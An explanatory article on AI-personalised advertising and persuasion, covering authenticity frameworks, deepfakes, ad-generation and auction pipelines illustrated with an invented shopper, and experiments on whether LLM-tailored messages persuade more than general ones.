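# Personalised persuasion by AI: how tailored ads and avatars affect what people take to be authentic

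## What personalised persuasion is and how people judge authenticity

Personalised persuasion means tailoring a message to its recipient in order to change what that person believes, wants or does. Shop assistants do it by observing the customer, while advertisers and political campaigns use data. AI systems can now write text for a single recipient, generate a photorealistic presenter who does not exist, and adjust both as the recipient responds. Researchers use the term "perceived authenticity" for how far a person believes that a message, image or speaker is what it appears to be, whether or not it is. This is separate from whether the message succeeds in persuading them.

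Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, offers reasons or feelings that bear on a choice and leaves the choice to the person. Manipulation works by means the person would object to if they noticed them, such as hiding the sender's purpose or timing an offer for a moment of distress. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and a tailored message can fall on either side. A letter that tells smokers with asthma what smoking does to asthma is tailored and honest, but someone could use the same knowledge of a person's illness to frighten them into buying a useless remedy.

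Personalisation comes in degrees. In the coarsest form, the sender writes for a group, such as one running-shoe ad for students and another for women over fifty. With a stored profile, the sender adapts the content, style or presenter to what it knows or infers about one individual, such as past purchases or a guess at personality. A live system also uses the person's reactions. For example, an embodied agent (a conversational AI presented through an avatar, a visible digital character) might detect hesitation over the price of the shoes and start talking about how long they last. Researchers who predict "hyperpersonalised" ads in virtual and augmented reality mean this live form. Microtargeting is the related practice of using data about a person or narrow group to choose which message that person receives. The message doesn't have to be written for that person, so a campaign can microtarget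 very precisely with three stock ads.

The profiling side of personalised persuasion matured first. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a statistical model could infer personal traits from Facebook Likes. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which about 85% of the time. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) then ran Facebook ads matched to users' likely personality and reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than with mismatched or generic ads. Critics replied that Facebook's own software had helped to decide who saw which ad, so the groups were not strictly comparable. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users to build psychological profiles of voters. The scandal made psychological targeting a public issue,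 though nobody has shown that those profiles swung an election. Throughout this period, people still had to write each version of a message. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write and converse, can now do that writing, and researchers have since tested whether LLM-tailored messages persuade people.

### Four questions about one advertisement

Consider a video ad in which a woman in her kitchen describes ten years of back pain and the cushion that ended it. A viewer who wonders whether the ad is authentic may be asking any of four things:

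1. Did the scene happen?
2. Is the speaker a real person, with the experience she claims?
3. Who pays for this, and does she mean what she says?
4. Did someone, or some software, compose this for me?

An ad can be authentic in one sense and not in another. If an actor in a rented kitchen reads a script about ten years of pain, the camera recorded a real scene, but the pain is invented. A patient who did recover and is paid to say so has a true story and a motive to embellish it. Even a sincere testimonial may reach a viewer only because an ad delivery system, the platform software that decides which user sees which ad, registered her searches for painkillers. A virtual influencer (a computer-generated persona that endorses products on social media) may be open about not being human, but the viewer still has to ask who pays for the endorsement and what sincerity could mean for such a character.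 A synthetic ad written for one viewer can show a scene that never happened, tell a false story, have no sincere speaker, and hide who paid for it or why she is seeing it.

Marketing scholars have argued about authenticity for decades without agreeing on a definition. In *The Concept of Authenticity*, Nunes and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers writing a new definition for each setting, such as advertising, tourist sites or reality television. Two frameworks are general enough to use here.

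Grayson and Martinec (2004), in *Consumer Perceptions of Iconicity and Indexicality*, borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce. A thing has indexical authenticity when people believe it has a factual link, in space and time, to whatever makes it significant, as when they believe that an actor left the handprints in a slab of concrete. It has iconic authenticity when it looks the way such a thing should look. The original US Declaration of Independence has indexical authenticity, but it has lost some of its iconic authenticity because it has faded. An 1823 engraving, though not the sheet that was signed, looks more like the document the signers saw.

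Grayson and Martinec interviewed 47 visitors at the Sherlock Holmes Museum and Shakespeare's Birthplace. Although Holmes is fictional, one visitor called the layout of his apartment authentic because it matched the books, down to the number of steps to the first floor. At the Birthplace, another visitor believed the beams were authentic because they looked weathered.

These two kinds of judgement need different evidence. People judge a likeness by comparing what they see with a picture in memory, but to judge a link they need evidence from outside the object, such as a certificate or a context they trust. A photograph used to supply much of both, since a camera needs something in front of it, whereas an image generator supplies only the likeness. A viewer who studies the skin and lighting of the woman in the kitchen is therefore using iconic cues to answer an indexical question, and developers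 train generators to get those same cues right.

Moulard, Raggio and Folse (2020) propose the other framework in *Disentangling the meanings of brand authenticity*. They define authenticity as a consumer's perception of how far one thing is "true to" another, and in a conference abstract of the same work they distinguish three types. True-to-fact authenticity is the match between what someone states or implies about a thing and the facts. True-to-self authenticity is the match between behaviour and inner motives rather than outside rewards. True-to-ideal authenticity is the match with a shared standard or exemplar. They tried to sort 49 earlier definitions into these types, and all but two fitted.

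In this scheme, fact covers whether the scene happened, whether the speaker exists and who pays, while self covers whether the speaker means what she says. *Refining the conceptualization of audience-perceived influencer authenticity* (Li, Hudders and colleagues, 2025) applies the same types to social media influencers, who face two sets of expectations because followers treat them both as online friends and as people paid to promote things. A generated presenter can do very well on the ideal by looking and talking just like a helpful customer, even though there is no fact or self behind her.

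The fourth question, "Did someone compose this for me?", fits these schemes least well because it is about the relation between a message and its recipient. Every sentence in a tailored ad may be true, but the ad can still mislead by implying that the speaker is saying the same thing to everyone.

### Errors in both directions

Perceived authenticity is a belief, so people can get it wrong by accepting fakes or by rejecting genuine material. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 short silent clips, half of them real. Viewers recognised 64% of the real clips as real. They identified as AI-generated only 43% of the clips that a model had made from a text description, but 79% of those that software had animated from a still image. The paper concludes that viewers tend to assume footage is synthetic, but its percentages do not support this, because viewers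 answered "AI-generated" slightly under half the time and half the clips were in fact AI-generated. Viewers did show this tendency with real nature footage, judging about 52% of it to be AI-generated.

Results for still images are similar. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that 165 users of an online test correctly classified 56% of real photographs and 52% of AI images, where guessing would give 50%. Pavão had hand-picked the most convincing AI images, which made the test harder, but users also mistook 44% of the real photographs for AI. Both error rates are likely to change. According to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), generators improve and people adjust what they expect a fake to look like.

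Deepfakes are generated or altered media that show real people saying or doing things they did not say or do. Once the public knows that deepfakes exist, a person embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it a deepfake and hope to be believed. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this advantage the liar's dividend. They argue that public education makes the problem worse, because such denials become more plausible as people better understand that video can be faked.

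Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The false claim raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing, even among members of the other party. When the scandal was shown on video, the claim raised support significantly in only one of four comparisons. This weakens the support for the theory, since Chesney and Citron had recordings in mind. The claim also did not work significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians could use long before deepfakes. However, the video experiments ran in February 2021 and November 2022, when convincing generated video was rare, and the one significant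 gain came in the later experiment. Video evidence may no longer be as hard to dismiss.

The idea has since spread beyond electoral politics. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, argues that a claim of fabrication can have procedural value for a defendant even if the judges reject it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for true information that people reject because they think it may be fake. People can also doubt each other as well as the content they see. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes users of Sora, OpenAI's video platform, who had begun to suspect that other commenters were bots. These remarks show that the suspicion exists but don't establish how common it is. For advertising, this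 implies that a real customer who describes her bad back may now struggle to be believed.

### Persuasion knowledge

People respond actively to attempts to persuade them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, list the three kinds of knowledge that, according to the model, a person has before receiving a message. For the cushion ad, topic knowledge is what the viewer knows about backs and cushions, agent knowledge is what she knows about the company and the speaker, and persuasion knowledge is what she knows about advertising, for instance that companies use testimonials because people trust other customers.

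The model's central prediction is that an act changes meaning when someone recognises it as a persuasion tactic. A compliment, for example, is now seen as a sales technique, and the person decides how to respond in light of their own goals. People often resist, but the model also allows for other responses. Researchers have found that thinking about a seller's tactics can even raise trust when people judge the tactic credible. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) traces the idea's spread through consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields.

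Personalised synthetic ads make it harder for viewers to use two of the three kinds of knowledge in the persuasion knowledge model. Viewers have little agent knowledge, or knowledge about the speaker, to draw on when the speaker has no history and no reputation to lose. They also need a cue to apply persuasion knowledge, or knowledge about persuasion tactics, and a viewer who sees only her own version of an ad has nothing to compare it with. This is an inference from the model rather than a measured result, but it is the reasoning behind most disclosure labels, which try to supply the missing cue.

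### Reading the numbers

Experimenters report effects in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. In the first experiment by Schiff and colleagues, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a fall of 10 to 12 percentage points, but the relative fall is about a quarter, which sounds larger. Relative figures need special care when the starting point is low. If one person in 10,000 buys a product, a 50% increase means one extra sale for every 20,000 people who see the ad.

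Many studies report standardised effects instead. These divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, so that results from different scales become roughly comparable. The experiment just described yielded gains in support of 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 moves the average person to about the 58th percentile of the group that saw no message. Schiff and colleagues call 0.1 small and 0.2 medium, citing benchmarks that psychologists drew up for correlations. The older convention for differences between groups calls 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The number is a better guide than the adjective. (A standardised regression coefficient, written β, works similarly: it gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more of some trait.)

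Odds cause the most misreading. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Viewers judged 48% of the real nature clips correctly, compared with about 71% of the real film clips, a difference of about 23 percentage points. The film figure is calculated from the odds ratio of 0.37 that Sarfraz and colleagues report, which means that the odds of a correct judgement were 63% lower for nature scenes than for film scenes. The odds for nature clips were about 0.92 (48% correct), and dividing by 0.37 gives odds of about 2.5 for film clips, or 71% correct.

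The outcome an experiment measures matters more than the units used to report it. In many studies of tailored messages, participants rate how persuasive an ad is or say which of two ads they prefer. These are opinions about the ad, and a person can find one phone ad far more appealing than another without being more inclined to buy the phone. To learn whether a message changed anyone's mind, researchers have to measure attitudes before and after the message or against a control group, and to learn whether it changed behaviour, they have to count clicks, purchases or votes. They also have to compare the tailored message with a good message written for everyone to isolate the effect of tailoring, because a tailored message may easily work better than no message and still do no better than a general one.

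## How an advertisement is built for one person

To build an online ad for one person, software collects data about her and guesses what she wants. A generator produces several versions of the ad, and a platform such as Instagram picks one in an auction. The process then repeats, and her response helps determine the next choice.

This section uses one invented example throughout. Ruth Keller is 54 and lives in Columbus, Ohio. She has told a chatbot that she wants to run a 10 km race in the spring. Fellside, a shoe company, makes a $130 running shoe called the Harrow. Ruth sees a 15-second video ad in which a grey-haired woman named Joan sits on a park bench, laces a pair of Harrows and says, "I entered my first 10K at fifty-four. I wanted shoes that would get me home again." A caption mentions the cushioned heel and 30-day returns. The caption is accurate, but Joan does not exist. A video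 generator made her and an LLM wrote her lines. Joan is Ruth's age and runs the same distance because the platform's software fitted those details to Ruth's profile.

### Collecting data and guessing what it means

Personalised advertisements rely mostly on data about people's behaviour. According to Instagram, advertisers can choose an audience by age, location and interests, or build one from a list of email addresses or visitors to their website. Instagram's models also use data on what a user does on and off the apps of its parent company, Meta.

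Conversations with chatbots are a newer source. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's exchanges with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads they see in most regions. In its example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see ads for hiking boots. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* describes a revised policy under which the company collects prompts, answers and feedback, and also what other people tell the chatbot about a user. If Ruth's daughter asks for gift ideas for a mother who has taken up running, her question may add to Ruth's record. (Headsets could add signals from the body, and the law limits some kinds of profiling.)

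The software uses such data to guess that Ruth is training for a first race, worries about injury and tends to click on plain outdoor photographs. Fellside doesn't receive this profile because, without her permission, Instagram does not give advertisers information that identifies a user. The tailoring therefore has to happen on the platform, where the data is.

The guess can be wrong. Ruth once bought football boots for her grandson, and the purchase looks like an interest in football. It can also be out of date. If she buys running shoes in a shop and the platform gets no record of the purchase, she keeps seeing shoe ads. Meta lost much of its ability to observe purchases in April 2021, when Apple began to restrict tracking on iPhones. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the change removed most of the identifiers that Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase,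 and how Meta now estimates many of those links statistically.

Meta also says that it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive topics to show people ads, so Ruth's remark to the chatbot about a sore knee should not affect the ads she sees. But if she later clicks on an ad for extra-cushioned shoes, the click is ordinary activity data, and it also suggests that she may have a sore knee.

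### Generating the versions

The generator starts with the seller's product record, usually a photograph, a description and a list of selling points, and whatever the platform has inferred about the viewer. From these it produces candidate texts, images or videos. The typical failure is inventing claims. For example, a model might have Joan add that physiotherapists recommend the Harrow, which is not in Fellside's list.

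Pictures can misrepresent a product too. Gao, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Object Advertisement Creative Generation*, ran 200 random pairs of furniture items through a simple pipeline of general-purpose models and judged only 7.5% of the resulting ads high quality. Some showed products at the wrong relative size, and one gave a chair an extra leg. The test was harsh because random pairing produces combinations no advertiser would choose, and the image model, Stable Diffusion XL, was already old. Similar errors still reach the public. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI confirmed that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an image-alteration tool. According to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026), a distorted picture of a bicycle had then run on Instagram for about a week without REI's knowledge.

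Choosing the presenter introduces a different kind of error. An advertiser can ask a model which of two ads is more persuasive, and *The Face of Persuasion* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2025) tested such judgements on ads that differed only in the race or gender of the person shown. With six racial groups, an unbiased judge should favour each about 17% of the time, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, favoured white people in 27% of its choices. GPT-4o also picked women more often than men, while QwenVL, a Chinese model, favoured men. Their explanations also relied on stereotypes about who buys what. An automated system could therefore show Ruth a presenter like Joan because of the judging model's assumptions about women of 54, whatever Ruth would prefer.

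### "Design Your Ad": a generator that reads click history

*Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-Sen University and the Chinese online retailer JD.com, is the most detailed public account of individual tailoring. It introduces Uni-AdGen, a model that produces an ad's text and image together from one shopper's past clicks. Earlier systems learned from click-through rates, the share of viewers who click, so they learned what the average shopper likes.

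To train the model, the researchers built a dataset called PAd1M from JD.com's records. It covers 1,145,371 users and about 18.9 million clicked images and texts, an average of more than sixteen per user. Products on the site typically have over ten alternative images and texts, so a click gives some information about the style a user prefers as well as the product. For each user, the researchers set aside one clicked ad as the target and trained the model to reproduce it from the product record and the user's other clicks.

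A click history contains two kinds of noise. Many past clicks are irrelevant: a teapot reveals little about how someone likes lipstick presented. And a relevant click may have come from the picture or from the words, with no record of which. Uni-AdGen handles irrelevant clicks first, by drawing ten from the history with probabilities that depend on how similar each past product is to the one on sale:

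$$p_i = \frac{\max(s_i + \epsilon, 0)}{\sum_j \max(s_j + \epsilon, 0)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity of past product $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A product with similarity 0.8 is four times as likely to be picked in a draw as one with 0.2. Less similar products are kept in the draw because the researchers found that they sometimes give useful hints about style. A second stage breaks the ten images and texts into small units called tokens, scores each for relevance and keeps the top 40%.

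The system inserts what remains into an instruction that also contains the product facts. The model then predicts the new ad token by token, first the text and then the image:

$$p(t, g \mid s) = \prod_i p(t_i \mid s, t_{<i}) \prod_j p(g_j \mid s, t, g_{<j})$$

Given an instruction, the model generates the advertisement's text tokens and then its image tokens. Every image token depends on the finished text, so the picture can match the words. To limit made-up details, a separate component supplies a cut-out photograph of the real product, and training pushes the model to use only the seller's selling points in the text.

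Xu and colleagues tested personalisation on 500 users by comparing each generated ad with the one the user had clicked. For images, they devised a measure that focuses on the background, because standard measures mostly reflect the product, which is the same in both pictures. For text, they used BLEU, which counts the short sequences of text that the two ads share. On both measures, a higher score means a closer match.

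| Version of Uni-AdGen | Background similarity | Text overlap (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| No click history | 0.617 | 0.225 |
| Past clicks chosen at random | 0.606 | 0.427 |
| Past clicks chosen by product similarity | 0.622 | 0.430 |
| Full system | 0.634 | 0.435 |

The full system scored higher than the best rival image generator (0.624) and the best rival text generator (0.373). Adding click history nearly doubled the text score but barely changed the image score. Randomly chosen clicks lowered the image score, although the paper reports gains on every measure at that step. More history did not always help, since text overlap peaked at ten past clicks and fell at twelve, and the image score was highest with five.

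Even the text result is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned Ruth's tastes from her past clicks, or just how JD.com sellers write product titles. Giving the model a stranger's click history would separate the two explanations, but the reported comparisons don't include that control. The experiment also measured resemblance to a past click, and nobody saw the personalised ads in a live shop, so the results don't show that they earn more clicks or sales.

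The generated material was mostly accurate. In a separate test on 500 products, without personalisation, reviewers accepted 92.6% of the images and 98.2% of the texts. The paper's examples of rejected material include an image of a wireless speaker that seemed to have a wire, and a text saying that a sealant "permanently" resisted discoloration when the seller had claimed only that it resisted it. At the 7.4% rejection rate for images, reviewers would reject about 74,000 in a catalogue of a million.

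### The auction

Each time Ruth opens Instagram, many ads compete for the same space. Rijo describes a first stage in which a Meta system called Andromeda cuts tens of millions of candidates to thousands, and a second in which another model, GEM, ranks them. The winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which Facebook (2017) set out for advertisers as follows:

$$\text{total value} = (\text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate}) + \text{user value}$$

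The bid is what the advertiser would pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that showing this ad to this person produces that result. User value covers the quality of the ad and people's reactions to it. Instagram's current help page lists the same three factors but calls the last one ad quality. Google's Display Network, which places ads on other websites, uses similar ranking factors, namely bids, campaign goals and a quality score (Google, *About the Display Network ad auction*).

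Suppose Fellside bids $3 per click and has two versions of its ad, a plain product shot and the video with Joan. The platform predicts that users like Ruth will click on the product shot 10 times in 1,000 showings and on the video 12 times. A meal-kit company bids $2 per click, and its ad is predicted to get 17 clicks in 1,000 showings. All three ads have the same quality term. The figures are invented, and the values are in dollars per 1,000 showings.

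| Ad | Bid × predicted clicks | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow, product shot | 3 × 10 = 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Meal kit | 2 × 17 = 34 | 5 | 39 |
| Harrow, Joan | 3 × 12 = 36 | 5 | 41 |

The product shot would lose to the meal kit ad, but the Joan ad wins because it is predicted to get two more clicks per 1,000 showings. To win with the product shot, Fellside would have had to bid more than $3.40 per click. Better-matched ads therefore reach people more cheaply, which gives advertisers a reason to tailor even when the gain in response is tiny. The winner pays less than its full bid. According to Facebook's guide, it pays the value it displaced from the losing advertisers, here about $34 per 1,000 showings.

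Two weaknesses follow from ranking by prediction. When a seller enters many versions, the winner tends to be one whose response the model has overestimated. And a high predicted rate doesn't mean that the ad changes anything. If Ruth has already decided to buy Harrows, she is very likely to click, and Fellside pays to reach a customer it already had. (Researchers have tested in the field whether personalised ads on Meta do better.)

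The quality term is also only a partial safeguard. Instagram's examples of what lowers it include sensationalised language, too much text in an image and users hiding the ad, but not the use of a presenter who does not exist.

### Learning from the response

After the ad runs, the platform records whether people watched, clicked, hid it or bought something. As more people respond, Instagram's models get better at predicting the ad's action rate and quality. Instagram does not name the algorithm, but a standard method for choosing between ads while still learning how well they perform is a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to try them all to find the best, but loses money on the poor ones. Similarly, showing a weaker ad loses sales, but the platform has to show it to learn whether it is weaker.

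Suppose the two Harrow ads have each been shown 1,000 times, and the product shot has had 10 clicks and the Joan ad 16. A conventional experiment would keep showing them equally often until the end. Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, starts showing the ad with more clicks more often straight away. Before each showing, it draws a plausible click rate for each ad, based on the results so far, and shows the ad with the higher draw. With these counts, the Joan ad has the higher draw about 88% of the time, so it gets about 88% of the showings. Its share rises towards 100% if its lead is real, but if the lead was due to chance, its click rate falls back and the product shot is shown more often again.

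The difference could well be luck, since two equally good ads would differ by six clicks or more in over a quarter of such trials. A bandit can also optimise for the wrong outcome. Clicks arrive in seconds, but people may take a week to buy a product and a month to return it, so software that counts clicks may favour an ad that arouses curiosity but sells nothing. Joan will also seem more persuasive than she is if the delivery system shows her mainly to keen runners.

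A contextual bandit extends the method by estimating the best ad for each type of viewer. It still can't learn much from Ruth alone. Distinguishing a 1.2% click rate from a 1.0% one with reasonable confidence takes about 43,000 showings of each ad, and Ruth may see the Harrow ad five times. The software therefore infers her preference mostly from the behaviour of other people whose records resemble hers.

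### What companies run in late 2026

Meta has automated most of these steps. In its Advantage+ campaigns, Rijo explains, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images and texts, and Meta's systems determine who sees which version, where and at what price. The shopping version, launched in 2022, could test up to 150 combinations automatically. In June 2026 Meta said that more than 8 million advertisers used its generative tools. It also said that from the summer its AI would use product data such as title, price and description to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. By October, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026), marketers could generate versions of one video with different lengths, captions and end scenes.

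Malik reports in *Meta, TikTok Unveil More Powerful Tools To Generate Video Ads Through AI* that TikTok has announced tools that turn pictures and text into video ads. Gao and colleagues write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are investing in image generators built into the pages where advertisers set up their campaigns.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. They appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads are chosen using the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation on, her past chats and the assistant's stored memories of her. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area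 or Switzerland. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health or politics, does not show chats to advertisers, and keeps ads separate from the model that writes the answers.

The advertiser still writes the ad. According to OpenAI's guide for businesses, *Ads in ChatGPT*, an ad's parts include a headline, a description and an image, and advertisers can add hints about the conversations where their product might be relevant. If Ruth asks ChatGPT for a training plan, she may see a Harrow ad chosen because of her question, but Fellside wrote it. This is microtargeting that uses an unusually revealing source of data, the user's conversations.

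### Made for a segment or for one person

Most automated advertising still targets segments of an audience rather than individuals. *Meta Ads* (DeFazio, 2026) advises advertisers to vary their opening lines, presenters and offers to give Meta more combinations to match with different audiences. If Fellside supplies the Joan video for women over fifty, Ruth gets an ad that suits her, but a very large number of other women get the same one.

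Meta's real-time assembly goes further, since two viewers may see different combinations of the same parts. An ad composed for one person includes some words or images that would not exist without that person. Uni-AdGen produces such ads in the laboratory. The clearest commercial case is conversation. PPC Land reports that more than 1 million businesses use Meta Business Agent, a chatbot that answers customers' questions and recommends products on WhatsApp and Messenger. Its replies depend on what each customer types.

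The technology for every part of Ruth's ad exists, but Meta's public descriptions do not show whether the company ever generates a whole video, including the presenter, for a single user. They also do not give the weights for the quality term in the auction or list the traits Meta's models infer. Ruth can open Instagram's "Why you're seeing this ad" feature to learn more about whom Fellside wants to reach, but Instagram's description of the feature does not indicate whether she could also find out there if her neighbour saw a different presenter.

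## Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

Ruth might have bought the shoes even if, instead of the video with Joan, she had seen one good ad shown to everyone. Experiments that compare a tailored message with a good general one have mostly found a small gain or none. In the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), personal data added about 0.4 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 8.5. Other experiments report larger gains, and much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared the tailored message with different things.

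### What a tailored message has to beat

Take a campaign that has several messages and can choose which one each person receives. Its gain from targeting is the average effect of each person's best message minus the effect of the best single message:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_m e_{im} - \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_{im}$$

Here $e_{im}$ is how far message $m$ moves person $i$, and $N$ is the number of people. The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that moves them most. The second is the highest average effect that any single message has when everyone gets it.

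Say the audience consists of two equally large groups, and two messages move their attitudes by these numbers of points:

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Each group's better message | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The best single message is B, which yields 3.25 points. Sending A to the first group and B to the second yields 3.75, so perfect targeting gains half a point. But a campaign has to guess who belongs to which group. If it misclassifies 20% of the people in each, the first group moves 3.8 points on average and the second 3.2. The overall average is then 3.5, which halves the gain. At 40% misclassification the gain disappears, and beyond that the campaign would do better to send everyone B.

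Targeting helps only if the best message differs between people, not merely if some people are easier to persuade than others. If A moved the first group by 8 points and the second by 4, and B's effects stayed the same, the groups would differ a lot in how persuadable they were, but targeting would gain nothing because A would still be the better message for both.

The benefit of matching in the table also depends on what it is compared with. If a researcher gives each group the message that suits the other, the average effect is 2.5 points, so matching seems to add 1.25 points. Matching adds about 0.6 points over a message picked at random, and 0.5 points over B, the message a sensible campaign would otherwise send.

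Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured this gain with political messages. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to a control group, a targeted message, a randomly chosen message or the single message that had done best in earlier tests. Targeting beat both the random message and the single best one, although its advantage varied a great deal between the two policies they studied. MIT News reported that targeting on a single attribute worked as well as targeting on several. The researchers had already tested the messages on other people and could see which ones worked for whom. An LLM usually lacks such results, so when it is given only a person's age and politics, its choice of message is a guess.

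### Experiments that found a gain

Matz and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models write messages for particular personalities. In their first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite ends of a trait, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. The 120 participants said which ad in each pair they found more effective and then took a personality test. Each standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference for the extravert ad that was 0.40 standard deviations stronger. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had none. When the researchers repeated the study with 471 people, the effects for extraversion, openness and conscientiousness shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29.

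That design compares a matching ad with a mismatched one, which makes tailoring look as effective as possible. A later study in the same paper made a fairer comparison, between personalised and generic ads. ChatGPT wrote personalised ads for 297 people, basing each on the person's most extreme trait in personality scores the researchers already had. Participants rated both kinds of ad. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised ad first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, neither difference was statistically significant.

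Even in the Rome result, the generic ad may have been weak, because the researchers asked ChatGPT only for "a short ad" and did not look for the best one. The payments were also hypothetical. In another of their studies, 320 people each saw just one iPhone ad and one political speech. Matching raised the ratings but not the sums people said they would pay or donate. Personality-matched political ads also rated well for persuasiveness in the four studies of *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024).

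The most cited result comes from live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers estimated the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view, relative to debates between two people in which the opponent had no personal data.

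| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human baseline. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%. This is the source of the widely quoted claim that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, a figure that excludes debates in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive.

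These results don't isolate the effect of tailoring, which requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives odds about 49% higher with personal data. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In their *Author Correction* of September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained that they had made a calculation error and that the correct P value was 0.07. They now write that the comparison cannot establish an advantage for personalisation. It can't rule one out either, because the interval runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise.

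In every condition of the experiment except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. The model's advantage may therefore have come partly from preventing this shift. GPT-4's writing style, as measured, was much the same with and without the data, so any benefit from the data probably came from which arguments it chose.

The 81.2% figure is the gain over human debaters, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The paper also describes the decisive role of personalisation as a consensus, but there is no such consensus.

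Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested tailoring with real money. American participants read six short posts from cancer research charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man also saw appeals meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Participants were not told which kind of post they were reading.

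The first experiment, with 658 people, found a penalty for false personalisation, and the second, with 642, found a gain from accurate personalisation. The evidence would be more convincing if both effects had appeared in both experiments. The six charities were also competing for the same ten cents, so a well-matched post could take money from another charity without making anyone more generous. Still, measuring the penalty is useful, because real profiles contain errors and most experiments give the model correct information. In both experiments, posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than those written by people.

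### Experiments that found little or none

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested tailoring on a much larger sample of 8,587 people. Participants entered demographic and political details, and a web application inserted these into instructions for GPT-4, which wrote a message on one of four political issues. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree would get a very different message than a 61-year-old religious conservative man who left education after high school.

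The tailored messages moved attitudes by 4.83 percentage points on average, and the untailored ones by 6.20. If both were equally persuasive, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about 23% of such experiments, so the result doesn't show that tailoring made the messages less persuasive. But there was no sign that tailoring helped, even when the model was given more attributes or different ones.

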